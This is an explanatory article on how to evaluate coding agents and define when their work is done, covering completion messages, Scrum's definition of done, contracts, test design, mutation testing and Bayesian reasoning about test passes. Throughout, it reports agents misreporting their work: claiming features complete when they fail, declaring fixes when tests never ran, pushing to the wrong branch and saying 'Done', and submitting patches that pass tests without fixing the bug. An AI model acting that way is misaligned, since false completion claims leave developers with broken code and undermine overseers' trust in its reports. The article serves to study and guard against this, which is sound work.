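# Evaluating Coding Agents and Defining When Their Work Is Done

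## What is a coding agent, and what does it mean for its work to be done?

A coding agent is a computer program that changes other software on request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A coding agent combines a language model, which produces text in response to text, with a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Someone types a request in plain language, and the agent works for minutes or hours, then returns the changed files with a message that the job is finished. Developers often haven't watched the work, so they rely heavily on that message being accurate.

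### From the request to the completion message

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the agent works. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as an instruction to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, including edits and test runs. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no further tool call. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

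The cycle ended there because the harness received a text reply with no tool call. The harness then returned control to the user without checking the folder for architecture.md. The agent may well have checked. Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, describes verifying results as a phase of the work, alongside gathering context and taking action, and running tests is one way to verify them. But the model picks those tests (self-tests, for short) and decides when they are enough. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model stops work on an ordinary request when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

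A coding agent's completion message is a claim about its own work. Verification evidence is a result that someone other than the agent can inspect or reproduce, and that helps show whether the change is correct. A test log can be verification evidence, but a statement that the tests passed is another claim.

On hard tasks, an agent's claim that it has finished is surprisingly weak evidence that the work is correct. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of requests with a budget of several hours per request, and graded every step with tests that were mostly hidden from the agent. Across all models, 65% of steps failed. When the agent reported completion and named no shortcoming, the failure rate was 57%, only eight percentage points lower. The difference varied by model, with the rate falling from 43% to 26% for Claude Opus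 5.5 but only from 86% to 82% for Grok 4.7. These failure rates are probably a poor guide to routine work, because the requests were demanding and, on most of them, a single missed requirement failed the whole step.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 work reports from real, everyday sessions between developers and agents. They found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This figure measures how often the reports were inaccurate, not how often the work failed. In one of the cases they studied separately, an agent reported that a list of pending items had grown from 6 to 14 when it had grown to 10, but the new files themselves were fine.

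Coding agents' reports of failure seem to be more reliable than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed the work was complete. The 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were all consistent with the record. The counts are small, but a developer risks little by believing an agent that reports a problem.

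### One record, saved or missing

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, includes a case in which an agent reported that a feature was complete when part of it did not work. The developer had asked the agent to check, item by item, that the feature was complete and working. The agent answered that all 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address (the number that identifies a machine on a network) and got an error because the database had no column called extra_ips.

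Suppose a team turns that failure into an eval, a repeatable test of an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the usual terms, and the missing-column example is enough to illustrate them.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A request with a starting point and conditions for success | "Let users save extra IP addresses", with a copy of the codebase |
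| Trial | One attempt at the task | One run of the agent, from request to final message |
| Harness | The software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands | Claude Code or Codex, without the model |
| Trace | The full record of the trial | Every message, edit, command and output |
| Outcome | The state of the code and its environment at the end | The edited files, and a database with or without the new address |
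| Grader | The code, model or person that scores the trial | A script that submits an address through the form and then queries the database |

If the agent writes "extra addresses are now saved" and the database holds no such address, the sentence is part of the trace and the empty result is the outcome. The grader in the table scores the outcome. Anthropic makes the same point with a flight-booking agent, whose message that it has booked a flight is a separate matter from whether the reservation exists. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the trials and collects the scores. "Harness" alone usually means the layer around the model.)

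Graders make mistakes too. A script that only checked for the word "Saved" on the screen would accept the broken version, which is a false pass. A script that required a column named extra_ips would reject a sound solution that kept the addresses in a separate table, which is a false rejection. A silent miss occurs when an agent submits wrong work as complete and nothing flags it.

Results from customer-service agents suggest when such misses are common. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) sorted the failed trials on one benchmark by what the agent wrote at the end. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could independently check the state of the system. Independent checking is a plausible explanation, but only one domain had it, so Advani could not separate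 its effect from that of other features of telecom.

### Trust in the agent and trust in the change

"Can I trust it?" can refer to the agent or to the change it has just made, and the two call for different evidence.

The evidence for trusting a coding agent is its success rate over many tasks. That rate describes the model and its harness together, since nobody runs the model without a harness. Measuring it also requires repeated trials. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts at whole tasks, but it solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries. Someone who saw only one of the successful runs would have greatly overestimated the agent's reliability.

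Deciding whether to trust a particular change to a codebase takes evidence about that change, such as a test that exercises it or a review of the code. The agent's success rate is less helpful because, even if the agent gets 90 changes in 100 right, the rate doesn't identify the ten that are wrong.

The two still interact, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct change and three in ten wrong ones. If an agent is right 90 times in 100, the suite accepts 93 changes, of which 3 are wrong, or about 3%. If an agent is right 50 times in 100, the suite accepts 65, of which 15 are wrong, or 23%. A change that passes is therefore about seven times as likely to be wrong if it comes from the second agent. The claim that evals should precede confidence is about trust in the agent, and means that a team should measure how often an agent succeeds before relying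 on it.

### "Done" in Scrum

Inside the agent's loop, "done" means that the model has stopped calling tools. Software teams already used the word more strictly. Scrum, a framework in which small teams build a product in fixed sprints of a month or less, has a Definition of Done. *The 2020 Scrum Guide* (Scrum Guides, 2020) defines it as a formal description of what an Increment looks like once its quality is good enough for the product. An Increment is a usable addition to the product that must work with everything the team added before.

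A team may not release an item that falls short of the definition of done, or even present it at the review that closes the sprint. The item goes back on the list of outstanding work. Every team must meet its organisation's standard definition as a minimum, or write its own if there isn't one. In either case, the developers doing the work can't waive it.

Acceptance criteria are narrower. They state what one request must achieve, and the guide does not mention them. Scrum.org, a training organisation, calls them a valuable complement that is "not technically part of Scrum" in *What is the difference between the DoD and Acceptance Criteria?*. Real Python's *definition of done* gives the example criterion "a valid discount code reduces the cart total", which would make no sense as a rule for every change. It describes the definition of done as a shared checklist, with entries such as passing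 tests, a completed code review and updated documentation, and an item must satisfy both the checklist and its own criteria. Microsoft's *Definition of Done* makes meeting the acceptance criteria the first entry on its sample checklist for a feature, but the practical requirement is the same. For the IP address feature, an acceptance criterion might be that an added address is still there after the user reloads the page, and the general checklist would add that the existing tests pass and that a colleague has reviewed the code.

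The same phrase sometimes refers to the agent instead of its work. *The "Definition of Done" for AI Agents* (2026), a post on Scrum.org, proposes that a team test an agent on 50 to 100 inputs with verified answers and require a similarity score above 90%. An agent that meets this standard can still produce a broken change.

### Tests, pull requests and continuous integration

Much of a typical checklist consists of tests, which differ in how much of the software they run. A unit test runs one small piece in isolation, such as the function that decides whether a string is a valid IP address. An integration test runs several pieces together, such as a real database and the code that saves to it, which is where a missing column would show up. An end-to-end test runs the whole application as a user would, from filling in the form to checking that the address appears on the page.

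A pull request proposes a set of changes to a shared codebase. Colleagues can comment on it, and the maintainers merge the changes if they accept it. In continuous integration, a server automatically builds the software and runs its tests each time someone proposes or merges a change, so nobody has to rely on a contributor's account of the results.

A case from Yang and colleagues shows why a definition of done covers more than tests. An agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch (a separate line of development) in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request had not changed. The user noticed because it still showed conflicts.

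### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

To grade a change automatically, an eval needs tests for both the new behaviour and the old. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard way of sorting them in *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. They looked for merged pull requests that resolved a reported problem and changed the project's test files. For each one, they ran the relevant tests before and after applying the human developer's fix. A test that failed before the fix and passed after it is a fail-to-pass test, which checks the requested behaviour. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which guards against regressions, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it.

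To grade an agent, the evaluation software restores the original code, adds the tests, applies the agent's change and runs all the tests. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test that does not run counts as failed. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, which protect old behaviour fairly broadly, but only one fail-to-pass test. Often, then, a single test is the only evidence that the agent did what was requested.

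### Plausible patches and correct ones

Researchers in automatic program repair ran into the limits of such grading well before coding agents existed. Their systems generated many small changes, known as patches, to a faulty program and kept those that passed its test suite. One of these systems, GenProg, reportedly repaired 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches using a distinction that is still used today between plausible patches, which produce the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct patches, which remove the defect.

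For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches was plausible. Some of the acceptance scripts had checked only that the program exited without signalling an error. The other 18 defects had plausible patches, but GenProg had a correct patch for only 2 of them. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, and some of these opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with GenProg's 18 and 2. When they reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, with corrected scripts and tests that exposed the bad patches, it produced no patches.

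Today's agents are far more capable than GenProg, and its ratio of 2 to 55 does not apply to them, but the distinction between plausible and correct patches still does. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on assessing patches, still calls a patch plausible if it passes the original tests, and correct only if it also matches the behaviour the developer intended. A patch that is plausible but not correct is an "overfitting" patch. By these definitions, a SWE-bench task counts as solved when it has a plausible patch.

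Deciding whether a patch is correct requires an oracle, the testing term for a way to determine the right behaviour. Suppose an agent's patch saves extra IP addresses but erases them when the user renames the server. It passes a test that adds an address and reads it back. Someone writing a test to catch the bug has to know that renaming a server should leave its addresses unchanged, and the request never mentioned renaming.

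## How do you write a definition of done that can be checked?

To define done for a coding agent, a developer mostly lists requirements, such as "renaming a server keeps its addresses", before the work starts and attaches a check to each one. The list is never complete, but the developer can tell whether each requirement on it is met from the result of its check, without relying on the agent's completion message.

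### From a vague request to a contract

Anthropic's guide to evals uses a login that accepts an empty password as an illustrative task. The task has two required tests, three code-analysis tools, a check of the security log and a rubric for code quality. The version below builds on those parts with invented details.

A developer might type "people can log in without a password, please fix". Three bad fixes would arguably satisfy that request. An agent could disable the login button while the password field is blank, but an attacker could still send a request straight to the server. It could make the server reject an empty password but still accept a request with no password field. It could also reject every login, much as Kali "repaired" programs by removing functionality.

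A contract rules these out by stating what the change must do, what the software must refuse, what must stay the same, what the agent may edit, and what quality rules apply.

| Part of the contract | Criterion for the login | Check | Evidence it leaves | Who controls the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Each blocked attempt adds an auth_blocked event to the security log | A script submits an empty password, then reads the log | The script's output and the log entry | The security team |
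| Cases to refuse | The server refuses an empty or missing password and opens no session | Two new tests | A failure before the fix and a pass after it | The developer who approved the tests |
| Unchanged behaviour | Correct passwords still work, and so does everything else | The existing test suite | The test log | The maintainers, through continuous integration |
| Limits on edits | The fix touches only the src/auth folder and no tests | A command that lists the changed files | The list | The maintainers |
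| Quality rules | No warnings about style, types or security, and readable code | Three analysis tools and a code review | The tools' output and the review | The maintainers and the code's owner |

The last column matters because a pass means less if the agent could have changed the check.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends a similar list, plus a rule for choosing the next attempt and a condition for stopping when blocked. For the login, the stopping condition might be "if the security log is unavailable, stop and report that".

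The agent also needs to see the contract, as the log criterion shows. Anthropic's guide advises that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task. An agent told only about the bypass cannot guess that a script will look for an event called auth_blocked, so the script would reject a sound fix.

Criteria can be too vague or too specific, and Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes both failures. The security firm's engineers were using Codex to look for bugs in open-source software. When they prompted it to "find bugs in [X]", it had no way to tell when it was done and kept returning trivial bugs. When they gave it the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants, it found none. A one-sentence description of the type of bug turned up many, and they reported nine. They also recommend stating what does not count as done. In the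 login contract, that could be "disabling the button is not a fix".

### A failing test, written first

For bug fixes, Anthropic's training material recommends starting with the test. The agent reproduces the bug as a test, runs it and confirms that it fails for the expected reason. The developer then has that test committed to the codebase, and only afterwards asks for a fix that leaves it alone. The first test for the login might look like this in Python:

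```python
def test_empty_password_is_refused(client, ana):
    response = client.post("/login", data={"user": "ana", "password": ""})
    assert response.status_code == 401
    assert "session" not in response.cookies
```

"client" represents a browser and "ana" is an existing account. The test sends an empty password and checks that the server returns 401, the standard code for failed authentication, and has not opened a session. On the faulty code, the login succeeds and the server returns 200, so the test fails. A second test sends the same request with no password field.

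The reason the test failed is worth checking. A misspelt address in the test would also have made it fail, because the server would have returned 404 ("not found"). A later pass might then show only that someone had corrected the spelling.

These two tests check one account through one address, and a phone app with its own login route could have the same vulnerability. Anthropic therefore goes too far when it calls a test that was written before the fix, and that the agent could not rewrite, "proof the bug is gone".

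### The commands and the completion report

The contract should name exact commands, so that the agent, the developer and the continuous integration server all run the same checks. Anthropic suggests listing them, with an example of healthy output, in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. For the login they might be:

```
git status --porcelain            # should print nothing: no uncommitted edits
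git rev-parse --short HEAD        # the version under test
pytest tests/auth/test_empty_pw_rejected.py
pytest tests/auth/test_null_pw_rejected.py
python checks/auth_log.py         # try an empty password, then read the log
pytest                            # the whole suite
ruff check .                      # style
mypy src                          # types
bandit -r src                     # security
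git diff --name-only a41c09e HEAD # files changed since the commit with the tests
```

A good completion report follows the contract line by line. This one, for commit 7be2d14, has an overall status of "not done" because a required check could not run.

| Criterion | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Server refuses an empty password | Pass | Test log; the same test failed on a41c09e |
| Server refuses a missing password | Pass | Test log; the same test failed on a41c09e |
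| Blocked attempt appears in the security log | Could not run | Connection to the log server timed out |
| Existing behaviour is unchanged | Pass | 412 tests passed, none skipped |
| Edits stay within src/auth | Pass | One changed file, src/auth/login.py |
| Analysis tools give no warnings | Pass | Output of all three tools |
| *Not verified* | | Login through the phone app; many attempts at once; readability, which the code's owner will judge |

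*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that every item of evidence should correspond to a clause of the specification. A reviewer can then check the evidence against the clauses and read the code closely only where the evidence is weak, instead of reading several hundred unfamiliar lines.

The final row is there because readers can easily assume that a column of passes covers everything. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) give a sample report that lists simultaneous payment retries across several servers as not verified, because the test environment does not model them. They also leave out an overall trust score, arguing that nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number.

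Even when a check really did pass, it may not have tested the required behavior. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to the web framework Django that was supposed to make a "flush" command send waiting output immediately. The agent left that command ineffective and instead added a flush to every write. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked only whether a flush had happened at some point, so the patch passed. The patch also broke previously working output objects that supported writing but not flushing. A reviewer would have been more likely to notice the gap from a report of the observation ("a flush occurred during the test") than from the claim "flush fixed".

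### Pass, fail and could not run

In the login report, the log server's timeout doesn't show whether the fix records blocked attempts. If the agent recorded a pass, it would be making up the result, and if it recorded a failure, someone might spend an afternoon looking for a bug in working code.

In another Django repair that Gao studied, an agent edited a function that the test runner calls at startup and used a name without importing it. The runner crashed before it reached either of the requested tests, so both results were unknown, but the agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. When Gao restored the original function for the startup phase only, the tests ran and failed.

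A different agent, working on the testing tool pytest, deleted a function's return value, and again no test could start. All four checks were recorded as unknown. Once Gao restored the return value, the check for the requested behaviour failed and the other three passed. If the only possible results had been pass and fail, the record would have shown four failures, three of them for behaviour that the rest of the edit had left intact.

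SWE-bench counts a test that does not run as failed, which is reasonable for a score, where the aim is to withhold credit. A definition of done can also treat work as unfinished whether a test fails or does not run, but it should distinguish between the two results because they call for different next steps.

### Evidence belongs to one version

Suppose the agent runs every command and they all pass, but it then tidies the code and accidentally removes the line that handles a missing password. The test log is genuine, but it comes from the code as it was before that edit.

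The remedy is to attach each result to an identifier of the exact code that was checked. Git, the usual system for storing versions of a codebase, computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so a new commit gets a new identifier. Similarly, under Gao's standard for a supported repair, the latest result of each required check must be a pass and carry a fingerprint of the final source code.

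*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Anthropic's guide of the same name) applies the rule to approvals as well. Its system for running agents at MewDesign, a design-software company, lets work close only if every required claim has passing evidence for the current version. In one case, a review led to a new commit after the tests had passed and a person had approved the release, so the system voided the approval and the test evidence. About an hour later, a reviewing agent found that the test results on the replacement were for an earlier state of the code, and it stopped instead of reusing them. This single episode, from a system audited by its own designer, shows that the rule can work but not how reliably.

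### Four ways to enforce the contract

The simplest way to enforce a contract is to put an instruction in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md, such as "run the tests before reporting a task complete, and show the output". This takes almost no effort, but Anthropic's best-practices guide describes such instructions as advisory and warns that Claude ignores parts of a CLAUDE.md that is too long. If the model skips the tests, the harness still accepts its final message.

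A script can block that message. Claude Code runs a "Stop hook" whenever the model tries to finish, and if the script exits with code 2 (programs return a numeric code when they close), the model has to keep working. After eight blocks in a row, Claude Code ends the turn anyway. Most other error codes let the action go ahead by default, according to Anthropic's guide to hooks. Pytest returns 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only runs pytest would show an error and let the agent stop. To block the agent, the script has to turn that 1 into a 2. A script that crashes usually lets the agent stop too, unless the developer sets the hook to block on failure.

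Scripts are poor at checking conditions that need judgement, so a third option is to have a separate model decide. In Claude Code, the developer sets a condition with the /goal command, and after each turn a small, fast model reads the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met or impossible. The main limitation, according to Anthropic's documentation, is that this evaluator runs no commands and reads no files. It can judge "all tests in test/auth pass" only if the agent has run those tests and the output is in the conversation. It could easily miss an edit made through a command after the last test run, or a relevant failure that never appeared in the conversation. Codex also has a goal feature, but it lets the model that did the work mark the goal complete, with instructions to audit the evidence first.

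The strongest of the four is a merge gate, which blocks a change unless it passes the continuous integration checks. This would have helped in the earlier case where an agent pushed its work to the wrong branch, because the server would have tested what was actually in the pull request.

A gate still checks only the criteria it was given, and some faults appear after the merge. Pang and colleagues give the example of a deployment service that returns a success code when it has only accepted a request. Their system therefore also checks which version is running and whether it is healthy. They acknowledge that the code can still change between a check and the action that relies on it, and that some of the limits on their agents are only written instructions.

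### Feature lists for work that spans many sessions

Long projects add another problem, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and each new session starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), agents building a copy of the claude.ai website sometimes declared the job done partway through, after seeing that earlier sessions had made progress.

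Anthropic had its agent write a definition of done for the whole product in the first session. This was a file of more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it and a "passes" field set to false. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for instance, has five steps, including clicking the button, verifying that a new conversation exists and checking that it appears in the sidebar. An agent that read the file could no longer mistake an unfinished product for a finished one.

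Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, explain how later sessions used the list. In each session, the agent read the progress notes, started the application and confirmed that it worked, then picked one failing feature. It built the feature, tested it in a browser, and changed "passes" to true only if the steps succeeded. The team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. The format doesn't prevent a bad edit, however, and the agent that built the feature also changed the field, so "true" is still the agent's claim unless someone keeps the evidence behind it.

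Because the list fixed hundreds of features at the start, later sessions also had to build in any design mistakes it contained. Anthropic's next design, described in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), postponed the details. One agent wrote a high-level plan. Then, before each stage, the coding agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and another agent challenged the proposal until they agreed on a contract. The contract for one stage, a level editor for a video-game maker, had 27 criteria.

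The second agent then tested the running application against the contract. At first it would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. Anthropic revised the agent's instructions several times before its grading was reasonable, and it still missed some bugs in deeply nested features. But the resulting game was playable, whereas a single agent given the same one-sentence request produced a game in which nothing responded to the keyboard. The full arrangement cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. This one comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the contracts, because the planning and outside testing changed too.

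### Evidence files for things no script can check

Some criteria can't be checked mechanically. Matsakis, a designer of the Rust programming language who works at Amazon, gives the example of a rule requiring a warning to appear prominently on every relevant form. A script can find the warning, but whether it is prominent is a matter of judgement.

*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026) suggests letting the agent make the judgement but requiring it to write an evidence file that records its reasoning and the inputs it relied on, such as particular functions and tests. Continuous integration then checks that the file exists and that the recorded inputs match the current code. If someone edits one of those functions, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider its conclusion.

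His tool Habeas Codicem works this way. Developers write requirements into a project's documentation, and the tool adds a test that passes only when an agent has explained how the code meets each one. The explanation has to include every function or test labeled with that requirement.

The reasoning goes unchecked, so a pass means that an agent has made an argument about the current code, and the argument may be bad. Matsakis's answer is to have other agents reread old evidence files for mistakes, even when nothing has changed. He expects this to improve correctness over time, since later agents may be better and the same agent can notice something new on a second reading. For the login, an evidence file would suit a criterion such as "the error message makes sense to someone who left the field blank", but it would be a weak substitute for the test that sends an empty password.

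### When a full contract costs more than the code

The login fix might be a single line, but its contract has two new tests, a log script, ten commands and a report, which together take longer to write than the fix. Writing a contract like this for every small edit would use up much of the time saved by using an agent.

Whether a criterion is worth writing depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose it takes ten minutes to write and check, and that without it one change in 50 would contain an error that the criterion would have caught. If the error takes an hour to put right, the criterion saves 1.2 minutes per change on average, and the developer should skip it. If the error lets strangers into customers' accounts and costs 200 hours, the criterion saves four hours per change. (The numbers are invented.)

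*Agentic Agile-V* (2026) turns this idea into four levels of acceptance based on risk. A spelling correction needs none of the evidence required at the higher-risk levels, where the minimum includes test results, known remaining risks, a link from each acceptance criterion to its tests, a reviewer's decision and, for changes to a live system, a way to undo them.

The size of an edit is a bad guide to its risk. Anthropic's best-practices guide recommends skipping the planning stage when a developer could describe the change in one sentence, and OpenAI advises against setting a goal for a one-line edit. That is good advice for renaming a variable, but a login fix that rejects empty passwords can also be described in one sentence, and it is riskier. A developer can reasonably skip the plan for the login fix and keep the tests.

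Whether a second agent should check the work also depends on how often the first agent makes mistakes. Anthropic found that a newer model could handle alone some tasks that had previously needed the second agent's checks, and that for those tasks the checks had become "unnecessary overhead". A team needs some measure of its own agent's error rate to know which tasks still need them.

Agents can also write much of the definition. Trail of Bits has Codex draft the success criteria, look for lazy ways to satisfy them and rule those out before the run starts, which takes much less time than writing the criteria by hand. A team can also write some criteria once and apply them to every change. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* gives the example of rejecting any database change that deletes a column without first moving its data.

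An agent that drafts the contract may misread the request and then write criteria, code and tests that all match the misreading. Sion and April propose that a person approve the contract before any code exists, with ambiguities listed as open questions, such as whether an administrator may read every user's documents. They argue that this review stays manageable because the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code. Their experiment did not test that claim, since it gave the verifying agents a specification directly and produced no contracts. In the experiment, an agent starting afresh from the specification caught more of 46 planted faults than the original agent's tests did, but a few of the tests it wrote were wrong.

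A definition of done can also be too precise too early. Matsakis recommends starting with a rough requirement while the design is still changing, and tightening it after finding a case it handles badly. For a new login page, "only the account's owner can get in" would be enough for the first day.

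## What does a passing test suite show?

A passing test suite shows that the software gave the expected results on the inputs tested. Evaluators can only infer that it works on other inputs and that the expected results were right. The reliability of those inferences depends on the tests and on how often the agent's work is correct before testing.

### A sample of behaviour

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 69 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of these, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. When the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs, 21 gave at least one wrong answer, and the worst was wrong 10,469 times.

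That is roughly the result to expect by chance. A program that is wrong on 400 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even the worst program had a 12% chance. If a program passes all 200, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1.5% of inputs, provided future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs.

Developers usually pick test inputs by hand, so no such bound applies to an ordinary suite. A well-chosen input, such as an empty password, can be as useful as thousands of random ones, but someone has to think of it.

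### Where the expected answer comes from

A test also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's output is right. For most real programs, nobody knows all the right answers in advance. Testers call this the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and to judge that answer, a tester needs to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

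A review of 83 studies suggests asking what someone would cite to justify a test's verdict. It could be a written specification, a separate program that does the same job, an earlier version of the code, or the current code. The current code is weak evidence of its own correctness. If a leap-year function wrongly returns true for 1900 and someone copies that output into a test as the expected value, the test will detect later changes but accept the existing bug. Language models are prone to this mistake. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, on average only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

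### The Django flush repair

Even when everyone agrees on the right behaviour, the assertion in a test may check something looser. Gao's Django case, in which an agent added a flush to every write and left the flush command itself ineffective, is a good example. Django passes output through a wrapper object, and calling flush on the wrapper should have sent any waiting output but did nothing. The official test replaces the real output with a stand-in that records calls. In simplified form:

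```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert terminal.flush.called      # has any flush happened?
```

Gao traced every recorded flush to the line that caused it. With the faulty patch, which came from the model Qwen3-Coder, both flushes came from the writes and none from the second line. With Django's own fix, the second line did cause one. The assertion gives the same result either way. A follow-up test separates the two repairs by clearing the record just before the flush command:

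```python
out.write("Working...")
terminal.flush.reset_mock()       # forget earlier flushes
out.flush()
assert terminal.flush.called      # did this call cause one?
```

| Version | Official test | Follow-up test | Output object with no flush method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fail | Fail | Works |
| Django's own fix | Pass | Pass | Works |
| Repair by another model, Devstral | Pass | Pass | Works |
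| Repair by Qwen3-Coder | Pass | Fail | Crashes |

The official test is even looser than this suggests. Gao deleted the test's `out.flush()` line and Django's own fix still passed, apparently because Python closes the wrapper when discarding it, which triggers a flush.

The official test is a normal fail-to-pass test, so it responds to the bug, but a patch could still pass it without fixing the bug.

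The case involves one issue and one faulty patch, which Qwen3-Coder produced twice. The wider study covers two fairly small open models and 31 tasks chosen because they might show such problems, so it can't establish how often this happens.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' rule combines what a team believed before the tests with what the result adds. Suppose that 80% of an agent's changes are correct, and that the test suite passes 95% of correct changes and 30% of wrong ones. (All these figures are illustrative.) The probability that a passing change is correct is then

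0.95 × 0.80 / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 93%.

The same suite says much less about the work of a weaker agent:

| Agent's success rate | Correct changes that pass, per 1,000 | Wrong changes that pass, per 1,000 | Chance that a passing change is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 60 | 93% |
| 50% | 475 | 150 | 76% |

A pass from this suite multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, whatever the odds were before. For the stronger agent, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to nearly 13 to 1.

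Confidence in a pass depends far more on the false-pass rate than on the false-rejection rate. If the suite never rejected correct changes, the 93% would barely change. If it passed only 10% of wrong changes instead of 30%, the 93% would rise to 97%. *BACE* (2026), a system that generates code and tests together, applies this reasoning by treating each test result as a reading from a noisy sensor, with an explicit probability that wrong code passes.

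A passing check is no evidence that a bug is fixed if the buggy code would have passed it too. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, took 2,548 checks that had passed while an agent was fixing bugs and reran them on the original code, where 46% also passed. Most of those were still useful as evidence that the agent hadn't broken something else.

The calculation also assumes that the test result provides new information. If the agent ran the same suite while working and kept editing until it passed, every change it submits will pass, whether or not it is correct. The suite may well have improved the work, but running it again mostly confirms that the agent ran it.

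### Coverage and planted faults

The 30% in the example is the figure a team is least likely to know about its own suite. Many teams measure coverage instead. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at decision points that the tests exercise, so an "if" is fully covered only when the tests have made its condition both true and false. Neither measure depends on the assertions, so a developer could delete every assertion from a suite without changing its coverage.

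Mutation testing is more direct. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty copy, or mutant. The share of mutants that make a test fail is the mutation score. Here is the leap-year function with two tests:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:           # % gives the remainder
        return year % 400 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0

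assert is_leap_year(2024)
assert not is_leap_year(1900)
```

The two tests run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. They detect only two of these four planted faults:

| Planted fault | Tests for 2024 and 1900 | With tests for 2000 and 2023 added |
|---|---|---|
| Third line always returns true | Detected | Detected |
| Third line always returns false | Missed | Detected |
| Last line always returns true | Missed | Detected |
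| Last line always returns false | Detected | Detected |

The extra tests raise the mutation score from 50% to 100% without changing the coverage. The score still depends on which faults the tool inserts. If the last line divided by 2 instead of 4, all four tests would pass, and only a test with a year such as 2022 would expose the mistake.

Gaps like these are common in mature projects. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) forced each decision in the compiled code of 11 open-source Java projects to go the other way. For 18% of the covered outcomes, the program took a different path and no test failed. A third of the methods with full branch coverage had at least one such outcome. In one method that builds a text description, the tests covered all eight outcomes, but seven could be reversed without any test failing, because the assertions checked little more than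 the opening words.

A surviving mutant doesn't always mean that a test is missing. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 surviving mutants and found that catching 11 of them required a different input and catching two required a stronger assertion. Eight were harmless changes, such as skipping a shortcut that made no difference to the result, and the last came from the measurement itself.

A suite can also miss many faults even when almost all of its tests are correct. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write test suites for 165 applications from detailed specifications. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote suites that caught only 55.5% of the planted faults, although 96% of its tests were valid, meaning that they passed on the reference program. One specification said that a command must accept several file paths, and a planted fault made the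 command ignore the second. A weaker agent's test supplied only one path, so it passed despite the fault.

A mutation score means more when the faults are subtle. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarse form of mutation testing, which replaces the code under test with a stub that does nothing and checks whether the tests fail. Agents' test suites passed this check more often than they passed a review for missing cases.

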